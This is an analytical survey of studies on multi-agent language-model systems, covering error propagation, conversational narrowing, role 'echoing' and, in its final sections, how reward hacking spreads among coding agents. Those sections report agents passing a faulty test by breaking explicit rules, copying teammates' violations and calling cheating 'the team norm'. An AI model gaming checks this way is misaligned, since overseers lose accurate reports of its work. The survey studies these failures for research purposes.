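Much of the result depends on which model writes last, but revision also seems to help, since GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last and 0.42 when it wrote first. Its factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, so accuracy probably fell in the main experiment because Llama wrote last.

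Jamshidi and colleagues also traced claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% as unsupported as before and made 7% worse. It deleted another 11%, which can lower the hallucination score without correcting anything.

Errors persist more when later agents can't see the original material. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested pipelines for financial analysis in which each agent received only its predecessor's text. Without checks, 60.7% of errors survived to the end, and a final check lowered this only to 58.4%. By then, earlier agents had turned checkable facts into confident narrative. For example, if an analyst agent turns a wrong revenue figure into a sentence about strong growth, the reviewer no longer has a figure to check. An error's probability of escaping rose from 24.6% to 89.3% along the pipeline.

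The two results probably differ because the later agents had different information available. Jamshidi's agents could still see the question, and models learn a good deal about photosynthesis in training. An agent that reads only another agent's account of a company's finances has neither advantage.

### Pipelines with fixed roles

Agents may not use the original material even when they have access to it. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models are less likely to correct earlier agents. In its experiment, four agents playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate decided in turn on 5,760 invented loan applications. Each agent saw the application and every earlier agent's full output, and the last agent made the binding decision. With a model of 3 billion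 parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With 2024 models of at least 70 billion parameters, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors.

The correction figures are hard to interpret because Bajaj and colleagues do not define a correction or break the figures down by model, and they state that they did not aim to establish a single correct lending rule. High agreement does not prove deference without a baseline for how often the four agents agree when they decide separately. The researchers ran a version with separate decisions, but they report the approval rates after a judge combined the votes, not how often the four agreed.

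The effect of the order in which the agents decided is better evidence. Across all 24 orders, the approval rate with Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, although the main text gives a narrower range of 14 percentage points for large models. On the wider figures, at least 21.7% of applications must have had different outcomes in the two extreme orders. If the agents almost always agreed within each order, they can't have been deciding independently, because the order would hardly have mattered if they had. Approval rates were consistently lowest when the risk manager went first, so later agents seem to have followed the first opinion.

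This shows that earlier agents influenced later ones, but not that they made the decisions worse. Sensitivity to order did not grow with model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, approval varied much more widely, from 36.4% to 95.4%. Its lower agreement may also reflect noise, since an agent that changes decisions at random will reverse some errors.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which kept the receiving agent's evidence the same and varied only the message from an earlier agent. It tested five receiving models on five benchmarks. The message overturned up to 32% of answers that would otherwise have been correct. In 94% of the cases the researchers audited, the agent switched to the wrong answer given in the message. Detecting and removing wrong messages recovered part of the loss.

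### Summaries of summaries

On long jobs, agents often have to pass on notes, even when a full record exists. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this reduces learning in 56 small text-based games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In each chain, eight agents played one attempt each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight attempts and kept its whole history. All six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, learned less in the chain, which by its end had reached only the level that the single agent reached after about four attempts.

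Liu then changed one part of the handover at a time. When each new agent received the complete record, it did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm by itself. When agents still played from a short note, but each note's writer could read the record of all earlier attempts, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising earlier summaries, not from the length limit. A rule that becomes visible only over several attempts is easily lost if each writer sees only one attempt and a note. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list changed little, so it is better to write each summary from the original record.

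Agents that repeatedly edit a document can damage it even when they have full access to the current version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were rare but severe, so a document can look sound for several rounds and then lose a large part at once. A steady pull towards an attractor would not produce such sudden losses.

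### When rewriting makes the news more varied

Even if rewriting pulls texts towards the same values, it may not homogenise a collection, because the effect also depends on which texts the rewrites replace. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, simulated this with 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022. AI agents replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles on each topic with rewrites of other articles on that topic. Johansen and Baumann then used embeddings to measure the average similarity in meaning between articles on the same topic.

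Danish coverage was quite uniform before any rewriting, with an average similarity of 0.838, partly because many outlets use copy from the news agency Ritzau. Replacing half of the articles with rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered the similarity to 0.809, and rewrites by GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout also lowered it. Among articles not based on agency copy, the average similarity started at 0.762, and rewriting raised it by between 0.019 and 0.044.

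If ten outlets publish nearly the same agency report and AI agents rewrite five of the articles, the rewrites differ from the five unchanged articles, so the average similarity falls even if the rewrites resemble one another. If the ten articles were very different at the start, five rewrites in a similar style raise the average similarity. The two sets of coverage also differed in topics and number of articles, so initial similarity may not explain the whole contrast. Within each set, however, the rewrites stood out most on the topics where human coverage was most uniform.

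The gain in variety also depended on the task. Under the standard prompt, agents had to restructure an article in the style of a named outlet and make it differ from the original. Similarity fell 45% to 64% less without the request to differ, and barely fell when agents were told to edit as little as possible. Under the standard prompt, combining two articles instead of rewriting one changed the similarity of the full coverage by at most 0.01, in no consistent direction.

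Johansen and Baumann also ran three successive rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2, in which agents could imitate earlier rewrites. When 10% or 25% of articles were replaced each round, similarity kept falling. When 50% were replaced, it fell to 0.809 in the first round but had risen to 0.821 by the third, when 77% of the pairs consisted of two AI-written articles. Variety can therefore shrink again once most pairs consist of two rewrites, though three rounds are too few to show where it would level off.

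When DeepSeek-V3.2 and a journalist adapted the same agency article for the same outlet, the model left out 25.4% of the named people, places and organisations, and the journalist left out 11.8%. The model omitted slightly more numbers, 14.8% compared with the journalist's 11.3%. Across the simulations, the conditions that increased variety the most also tended to omit the most source information. Someone who reads several outlets to check a story could therefore find that the accounts differ more but contain fewer names and figures to compare.

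## Conversation among agents with no outside input

Agents that talk among themselves with no topic or outside information have only a prompt and one another's messages to go on, whereas agents in a transmission chain start from a given text. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models in such conversations, under 73 conditions. The agents kept using new words but expressed a narrow range of meanings, which the researchers call semantic collapse. A single model might do the same when it reads only its own text, so imitation may not be the cause, even though it appears to be.

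### Three agents and no topic

In the basic experiment, three agents run on the same model. The prompt gives each agent a name, lists the other two and places them all in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". In each round, the agents write in random order. A separate model decides whether a message invites a response, and if it does, the other two agents react. Agents see the latest messages and some older ones that a program retrieves from the stored conversation. Kong and colleagues ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

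They divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and used four main measures:

- **Vocabulary:** the number of different words in the conversation so far.
- **Distance from the start:** 1 minus the similarity between the embedding of a block and that of the first block.
- **Distance between runs:** the same calculation for blocks at the same point in separate conversations.
- **Vendi score:** the effective number of different meanings in a set of texts.

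The Vendi score resembles the effective number of independent opinions. For n texts, take the table of similarities between every pair, divide it by n and find its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all n texts have the same meaning and n if they have nothing in common. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as 1.38 texts. Kong and colleagues divide the score by n, so its maximum is 1.

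As a check that distance reflects meaning, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. The ratings fell as distance rose, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

### More words, few new meanings

After 500 rounds, an average conversation contained 3,572 different words, and the number was still growing. Much of this growth would happen without any new ideas, since drawing words at random with the same frequencies as in the conversations would have produced 3,382 different words. In the last 200 rounds, however, the agents introduced 0.70 new words per 100, about twice as many as random drawing would.

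Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the start was only 0.192. This distance is zero in the first block by definition, rises quickly and then levels off, so a low value shows that a conversation stayed near its opening, not that it became narrower. Using blocks of ten rounds also lowers the figure, because combining messages averages out their differences. By comparison, two single messages on the same topic were 0.41 apart on average.

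Measures that do not depend on the opening give better evidence of narrowing, though one of them, the Vendi score, changed little. The researchers repeatedly drew ten short snippets from one part of a conversation, and the average score fell from 0.716 in the first third to 0.696 in the last, or from 7.2 to 7.0 distinct meanings out of ten. The change was clearer with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and does not use embeddings. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, while the main topic's share rose from 71% to 84%.

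Kong and colleagues also compared agents with people. They gave six questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit to groups of three agents, then compared 20,000 tokens of the agents' conversation with 20,000 tokens of the human comments. The average distance from the start, measured between 200-token passages, was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for agents, and it was greater for people on all six questions. For 20 short passages, the Vendi score, a measure of the number of distinct meanings, was about 11 for people and 5 for agents.

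The human discussions had many more participants than the agent discussions, but adjusting for this left most of the gap. The difference in distance fell from 0.140 to 0.126, and the difference in Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225. A harder problem is that people on r/AskReddit often answer the question without reading the other answers, and sorting comments by time puts unrelated replies next to each other, whereas the agents had to react to one another. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing separate answers with a conversation, rather than from differences between people and models. A long chat among three people would be a fairer comparison.

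### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in 200-round conversations with three runs per model. The table gives the average change for some of them, with a range where the researchers tested several models. Positive numbers mean more variety.

| Intervention | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid earlier topics | +0.02 to +0.09 | −0.05 to 0.00 |
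| Three brainstorming roles | −0.11 to −0.02 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Longer messages | −0.05 to +0.06 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| More varied selection of memories | −0.07 to +0.03 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Three different models | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Five agents | −0.08 to +0.08 | −0.19 to +0.02 |
| AutoGen, other software for running the group | −0.01 to +0.20 | −0.12 to +0.05 |
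| Reduced sycophancy | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Unrelated passages every 30 rounds | +0.05 | −0.02 |

None of these increases was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Raising the temperature can make agents' words more varied without making their ideas more varied. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its average embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At the highest setting, the agents wrote strings of unrelated words, symbols and scraps of code. Blocks of gibberish have similar embeddings, so the low distance does not mean that randomness narrowed the agents' ideas. Moderate temperatures generally gave the greatest distance, but no setting reliably improved on the default of 0.9.

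Prompts had mixed effects. One told agents to treat their memory as a blacklist and to change the topic, setting and other features of their writing. With this prompt, conversations moved further from their starting point for all four models, though not significantly. Another prompt gave the agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", whose job was to prevent early agreement. This reduced variety, probably because the prompt also asked for research ideas and so gave every conversation the same subject. Detailed personas did not help either, even when the agents were given the biographies of the economist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo.

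Long-term memory does not seem to be the reason the conversations change so little. Without it, agents on GPT-4-mini used more words, but both distances fell. Penalising words that would make a message resemble recent ones did not help Llama 3 8B either. The penalty covered at most six messages from the previous three rounds, so agents could still return to anything older.

Groups that mixed GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 moved about as far from where they started as groups running on one model, and the mixed groups' conversations were more similar to one another. Adding agents had no consistent effect. Because of the cost, the researchers tested ten agents for only 30 rounds, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations in large groups.

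One experiment provides evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever someone else has said, as the main cause of narrow conversations in one small model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers changed the model's internal activations while it was running to make it less sycophantic. On a separate test, its preference for answers that matched a user's views fell by 58%, and it began its answer with "No" when asked whether 2 + 2 = 4. Its conversations were still about as narrow as before. Two models that their makers had modified to refuse less also showed no significant improvement, but the role of safety training is less certain because the researchers compared them with different models, not with unmodified versions of the same ones.

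Outside material shifted the conversations only briefly. Every 30 rounds, the program added an unrelated passage to the agents' prompts but did not save it in their memory. Agents that regularly search the web or receive new files would keep that material in their context, and the experiment did not test whether this would broaden their conversations.

The experiments found no dependable remedy, but with only three runs per model, they could have missed useful effects. AutoGen raised Phi-4's distance from the start by 0.20, more than doubling it, but the increase was not statistically significant. The instruction to avoid earlier topics raised GPT-4-mini's distance by 0.09, from a baseline of about 0.11.

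### Why diversity training only seemed to help

Diversity training was the only intervention that produced significant increases in distance in meaning. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen 7B during the conversation, rewarding messages that were far in meaning from the opening, the last two rounds and the other agents' messages. The average distance from the start rose by 0.40 and the distance between runs by 0.26.

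But the agents had stopped writing sensible text. One run filled with variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with scraps of code, while the other runs produced different nonsense. The distance from the start jumped early because the nonsense was so unlike the coherent opening. When the researchers measured from the second block instead, the increase was only 0.09 and no longer significant. The distance between runs grew because each run repeated its own kind of nonsense. Vocabulary soon levelled off, whereas it kept growing without the training.

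A new idea and a breakdown in language can both score high on a measure of distance, and here the training rewarded distance directly. Any attempt to increase variety therefore needs a separate check that the text still makes sense.

### One model reading its own output

In the most informative control, Kong and colleagues removed the references to other agents from the prompt and let a single model continue from its own output for 200 rounds, with the same memory system. Its distance from the start also rose early and then grew more slowly. Compared with a group of three agents, the average distance was 0.05 higher for DeepSeek-V3, about the same for GPT-4-mini, and 0.06 to 0.07 lower for Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. None of these differences was significant after correction.

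The slowing can therefore happen without other agents. For two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, other agents even seemed to add variety, since separate conversations among three agents were significantly less alike than separate monologues. Monologues also used fewer different words. A growing vocabulary may therefore explain why a group's conversation looks more varied than it is.

The result matches the control by Zheng and colleagues, where much of what looked like social influence also occurred when a model wrote alone.

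Induction heads are a plausible mechanism for repetition. These components of language models find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next, whether the earlier text came from the model itself or from another agent. Kong and colleagues replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 places where a word had appeared before. In 61% of them, the model's top prediction was the word that had usually followed. But induction heads do this with any text, and the researchers found that the effect strengthened only modestly over the conversation.

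They also report that words rare early on tended to disappear. After 200 rounds, 17% of them were still in use, compared with 92% of the common words. This is weaker evidence of a loop than it appears, because a word that turns up once by chance often won't turn up again.

Compression gives more direct evidence that a conversation's own history matters. The program gzip needs less space for a passage when it has already processed similar text. Later blocks compressed better after earlier text from their own conversation than after text from another conversation by the same model, and this advantage grew slightly over time. Conversations therefore become more predictable from their own past, beyond what the model's general habits explain.

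The basic experiment can't separate how much of the narrowing comes from imitation and how much from self-conditioning, because all three agents were copies of one model and each read text much like its own. An agent with no history would also stay close to its first message, since neither the model nor the prompt changes. The study didn't test such an agent, and even the agents without long-term memory saw the recent conversation. A better test would have the same model continue the same history several times, with messages written by the model itself, a copy, a different model or a person.

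Groups that mix models could also reveal imitation, because their members start with recognisable styles. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a round of conversation. In groups that used a single model, it was right 93% of the time in the first 200 rounds and 99% in the last 200, so the models evidently did not drift towards a common style. The researchers did not apply the classifier to mixed groups, which would have shown whether their members became harder to tell apart. For now, the narrowing seems to come mainly from a model conditioning on its own kind of text, and there is no clear sign that other agents make it worse.

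### Taking over a partner's role

Imitation is easier to see when two agents should be behaving differently. In *Echoing* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues had a customer's agent negotiate with a seller's agent over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own goals and private information. In one conversation, the customer's agent began acting as the hotel and offered a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers call it echoing when an agent abandons its role and mirrors its partner.

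The study covered more than 2,500 conversations with 22 versions of the customer's agent, which differed in model and reasoning effort. GPT-4o read the completed conversations and marked the first message that did not fit an agent's role. Its judgements agreed with human ones 91.1% of the time in a sample of 150.

Echoing rates differed greatly between models and kinds of deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the kind of deal, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17% for industrial supplies to 58% for cars. Larger models did not always echo less, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 echoed in only 11.5% of conversations. Echoing began after 7.6 turns on average, so a test of a few messages would usually miss it. Success rates would not reveal it either, because echoing did not prevent a deal, and 93% of all conversations ended in one.

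Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and low, medium and high reasoning effort gave almost identical rates. Clearer prompts helped somewhat, but the most susceptible models still echoed often even when the prompt stated explicitly that the agent represented only the customer. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disordered.

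Requiring each reply to state the agent's role in one field and its message in another worked better. The environment passed only the message to the partner. With this format, echoing fell to about 9% across the GPT and Claude Sonnet models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested. They did not test the format on Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates, because those models could not combine it with tools, so the fall should not be read as one from 70% to 9%.

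The format may work because it makes the agent state its role just before each message, where the role can influence what the agent writes next. If so, the format uses the same dependence on recent text that can otherwise lead an agent to imitate its partner.

Some echoing may also come from training rather than imitation. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents did, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data favour the business side of such exchanges. A model trained extensively to serve customers could take on the seller's role without copying its partner. However, the researchers tested more customer models than seller models, so the two rates can't be compared cleanly. Pairing a customer's agent with a partner that doesn't talk like a seller would help to separate the effects of training from imitation.

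Echoing also depends on the agents' roles. When the researchers replaced the deals with a medical consultation, most models did not echo at all, although Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30% of conversations. The researchers suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps the agents stay in their roles. The lack of competing goals could also explain the lower rates, and a judge may find echoing harder to spot when both agents are expected to share knowledge.

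### How group structure affects ideas

A shared task keeps a group of agents on one subject, and some agreement is useful, but many such groups may produce the same idea. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents, mostly using DeepSeek-V3, discuss 20 research topics. Each group produced one research proposal, and 50 groups worked separately on each topic in every condition. They measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score. When five doctoral students compared sets of proposals for variety, the score matched the majority's judgement 87% of the time.

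The roles in a group made a large difference:

| Group | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers with no leader | 8.08 |
| A senior leader with junior members | 6.93 |
| Senior, mid-career and early-career researchers | 6.08 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

These scores do not fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that authority suppresses variety. Groups with a leader produced more varied proposals than groups with no roles, including on the study's other embedding-based measures. In a separate test where all members had equal standing, senior researchers' proposals were more varied than junior researchers'. The low score for experts from different fields may reflect subject matter more than authority. On neuroscience, for instance, their titles kept combining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses, while the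 junior groups' titles ranged from attention to memory replay.

Within a group, however, members did follow the leader. Their messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening message in groups of junior researchers. About 61% of leader-led discussions contained replies that opened with deferential phrases such as "Building on", and fewer than 1% contained open disagreement. Conformity within groups can coexist with variety between them if different leaders choose different directions, much as separate worlds in the Music Lab had different hits.

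The more varied proposals were not much worse. The experts' proposals scored highest overall, at 8.50 out of 10, and the junior researchers' scored lowest, at 7.88, but the junior groups' proposals were rated the most workable. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and graded the proposals, so the scores are only a rough guide.

Larger groups were not much more varied. Chen and colleagues divided the Vendi score by the number of agents and found that the ratio fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives Vendi scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, a slight increase. Because each group wrote one proposal whatever its size, the falling ratio makes adding agents look worse for variety than it was.

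Groups began with the most varied ideas when they used the nominal group technique, a method from research on human groups in which members write down their ideas before they see anyone else's. Another method divided the agents into small random subgroups in every round, so that no agent read the whole discussion. Variety recovered midway through these discussions, and the subgroups kept up the highest rate of critical exchanges in the later rounds. Chen and colleagues report the same ranking of methods with GPT-5.1, though that model's proposals stayed in a narrow range under every method.

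Separate phases may not suit every model. In one comparison, subgroups reduced variety for the reasoning model o1-mini, but the roles also differed between the conditions, so the subgroups may not be the cause. The main comparisons are between kinds of groups, not between groups and the same model working alone. They show that a group's structure affects the variety of its ideas, but not how much conversation itself reduces that variety. Discussion also does not always narrow the range of ideas from round to round. Within a session, the agents' ideas became somewhat more varied even as the general direction settled.

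### When models train on one another's output

None of these conversations changes the models themselves, so each new conversation starts afresh. Training creates a slower feedback loop. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) considered several developers that each start with shared public data and their own private data. Text from their models is published online, and each developer trains its next model on a mixture of its original data and text from all the models. Vu and colleagues derived formulas for this process in linear regression, a simple statistical setting, and ran experiments with language models. They found that models can learn concepts missing from their own data, because other developers' private data reach them indirectly, but can also become more alike on tasks they share. These changes are stored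 in the models' parameters, so unlike narrowing within a conversation, they carry over to every later use. Agents that have never exchanged a message can then resemble each other because of shared training. The two loops may also reinforce each other, since Kong and colleagues point out that text from closed conversations could have lost variety before any model trains on it.

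## Copying from a shared record of work

A shared record of work often includes a verdict on each entry. For example, coding agents may see their teammates' code and whether it passed an automated check. If some of that code passed by breaking the task's rules, later agents can learn from the record how to break them and see a sign that breaking them is tolerated.

Passing an automated check by breaking the rules is a form of reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses the term for any strategy that scores well on a measure without being what the designers wanted, and reports that models increasingly cheat on tests. How often violations arise is a separate question from how far they spread, because an agent may rarely come up with a harmful shortcut yet readily follow one that another agent has started (*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

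### One faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on both questions, using six frontier models. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and about 80% of these ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass that test only by breaking a rule in its instructions. The instructions also let the agent stop and explain why it could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either reported the faulty test or submitted code that failed it.

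When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file containing its teammates' code from the previous round. Software had labelled the code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of agents broke the rule. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and were not shown the sentence.

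Of the agents who saw a teammate's violation recorded as accepted, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. These figures appear to come from the live teams, and if so, they probably overstate the effect of seeing a violation. Agents are more likely to break the rule on some problems than on others, so a team working on one of those problems is more likely to produce both a first violation and further ones, even without copying.

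Planting the violations avoids this difficulty. In a later experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted violations the record contained:

| Model | No violation in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% broke the rule | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first violation accounted for most of the rise, though for GPT-5.6 Luna the rise was 52 percentage points, not the 90 that results from the live teams suggest. Violators did not need to be in the majority. When one of six teammates in an unlabelled record had broken the rule, 61 of 80 agents also broke it. Agents that answer questions among peers mostly resist one or two peers who give wrong answers, so something other than the number of violators must explain the result here.

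### Permission or method

Agents may treat an accepted violation as permission, because it shows that the group or the system tolerates it. They may also copy it as a method, because every honest solution fails the faulty test and the violation is the only passing code they can see.

The sentence about acceptance is good evidence for permission, since the single agents that read it had no code to copy. But these agents weren't in a group either, and the sentence may simply have changed their understanding of the goal from writing correct code to writing code that passes.

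Vaid also showed agents the same violation with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Across the label experiments, agents' odds of copying an accepted violation were 22 times their odds of copying one with a rejected, reversed or missing label. Odds ratios make differences near 100% look very large. For example, the fall from 96% to 68% is 28 percentage points, but it is an elevenfold fall in the odds, from 24:1 to about 2:1.

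The same figures support the other explanation, because 68% is a high rate for copying something that an audit had condemned. When there were no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents (64%) broke the rule after seeing a teammate's violation. Only 6% did when the record was empty and the sentence was absent. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that the code contributed more than the sign of approval.

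Agents copied some examples more than others. In Vaid's first experiment, showing single agents a working violation with no author raised rule-breaking only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate did not increase it further. Later experiments planted code that a real agent had written in the live teams. Agents copied violations by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and violations by the experimenters in 11 of 84.

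The supposed author of a violation made only a small difference. All 84 agents copied an accepted violation presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the identical code when Vaid presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require another agent. Similarly, the output of a model that reads only its own text can narrow as much as that of a group in conversation.

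In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested how a peer's messages affect agents when there is no solution to copy. They put 1,260 agents in teams of three, again with one faulty test per task, but gave each team member a different task. A scripted fourth member posted that it had cheated and that everyone did, posted that it had left the test failing and reported it, or posted nothing. The message about cheating named the shortcut but included no code.

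On average, 66% of agents cheated with the cheating peer, 63% with the silent one and 56% with the honest one. These averages include several models that cheated almost always or almost never, whatever the peer posted. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate varied more, from 98% with the cheating peer to 78% with the silent one and 45% with the honest one. After reading the cheating peer's message, some agents justified their own violation as "the team norm", although only one teammate had posted. In teams with the cheating peer, 14% of the agents that cheated called it normal or common practice, compared with 3% in teams with the silent one.

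The high rate with a silent peer fits Vaid's finding about acceptance. Every agent's instructions stated that the task is accepted when all tests pass and that the agent had already failed three times.

### Rejected violations and new problems

Agents may copy a violation even after a reviewer rejects it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission before other agents saw it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 violations, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a violation in the record (34%) broke the rule. The experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. In Vaid's other experiments, agents with an empty record broke the rule about 6% of the time without the sentence about acceptance and 44% with it, so it is hard to tell how much of the 34% came from seeing the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected violations from the record helps.

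Rule-breaking can also carry over from one problem to the next. Agents solved one problem with an accepted violation in view, then a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the second problem, 70% broke the rule, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The effect therefore carried over mostly through the conversation itself. Agents that had seen the accepted violation had probably broken the rule on the first problem, so they may have been following their own example on the second.

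### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a violation would spread. Every agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent broke the rule in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest, which left 191 live agents in each network.

On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that broke the rule rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, a compound growth rate of about 40% per round.

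The planted violator cannot have caused all of the rule-breaking. Its six neighbours make up about 3% of a network's live agents, but 11% broke the rule in the first round after the planted violation. A separate experiment points to teammates' failures as another source. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% broke the rule, although they had no violation to copy. None did when the record was empty. Rule-breaking in the networks therefore had many starting points. The 40% describes how fast it became more common, not how many agents each violator influenced.

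Copying still seems to have played a large part. Agents with at least one violating neighbour broke the rule 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. Vaid did not assign the live violators at random, so this gap is less reliable evidence than the results with planted records. Rule-breaking reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

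On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This total again counts agents once per round, and is consistent with four networks of 191 live agents over four rounds. At most 24 of those agents had the planted violator as a neighbour, so there were at most 96 chances to copy it directly. At a rate of 44%, about 42 of these would have led to a violation, so it is still striking that none did. Whether rule-breaking spreads evidently depends a great deal on the problem, but two problems are too few to show why.

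### Warnings from honest agents

In the networks, warnings from the honest agents kept rule-breaking at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. Each warning named the faulty test and the rule.

Warnings had an even larger effect in small teams. When the record contained an unlabelled violation, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that broke the rule from 54 to 18 of 84, whereas a message from the violator recommending its approach made no difference. In the experiment with one violator among six teammates, one warning cut the number from 61 to 12 of 80, and a second cut it to 2.

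Warnings were much less effective when the violation was labeled as accepted. In that case, 82% of warned agents still broke the rule, compared with 20% when the violation had no label. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts any violation. This advice is sensible, but the experiment varied the label, not the timing of the warning, so an early warning might also become less effective once a violation is accepted.

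A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced copying in some models more than others, even when the violation was marked as accepted. GPT-4.1's rate of copying fell from 86% to 44%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 61% to 32%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%.

### Which models copy

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested broke the rule more often after seeing an accepted violation, and so did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted violation.

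Ozer and colleagues found a similar contrast. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they mentioned the peer's cheating in about 90% of their final reports. No other model mentioned it in more than 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, but it was not imitating the peer, because its agents never opened the peer's message. In 86% of cases, their code already passed the faulty test the first time they ran it.

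The order was reversed in a study with older models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, first trained small open models on coding tasks until they often passed a weak automated check without solving the task. They then showed 3, 5 or 10 of a trained model's passing submissions to an ordinary agent as examples of its team's work. The examples came from other tasks, so the agent could reuse the approach but not the answer. These are the shares of submissions in which some of the ordinary agents adopted the approach, using the more influential of two trained models:

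| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The instructions may explain part of the reversal. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and an approved way to report a faulty test. The agents in this experiment had neither, and their prompt recommended looking at the team's earlier solutions. The studies also used different Claude models, and the table shows how much one version can differ from the next.

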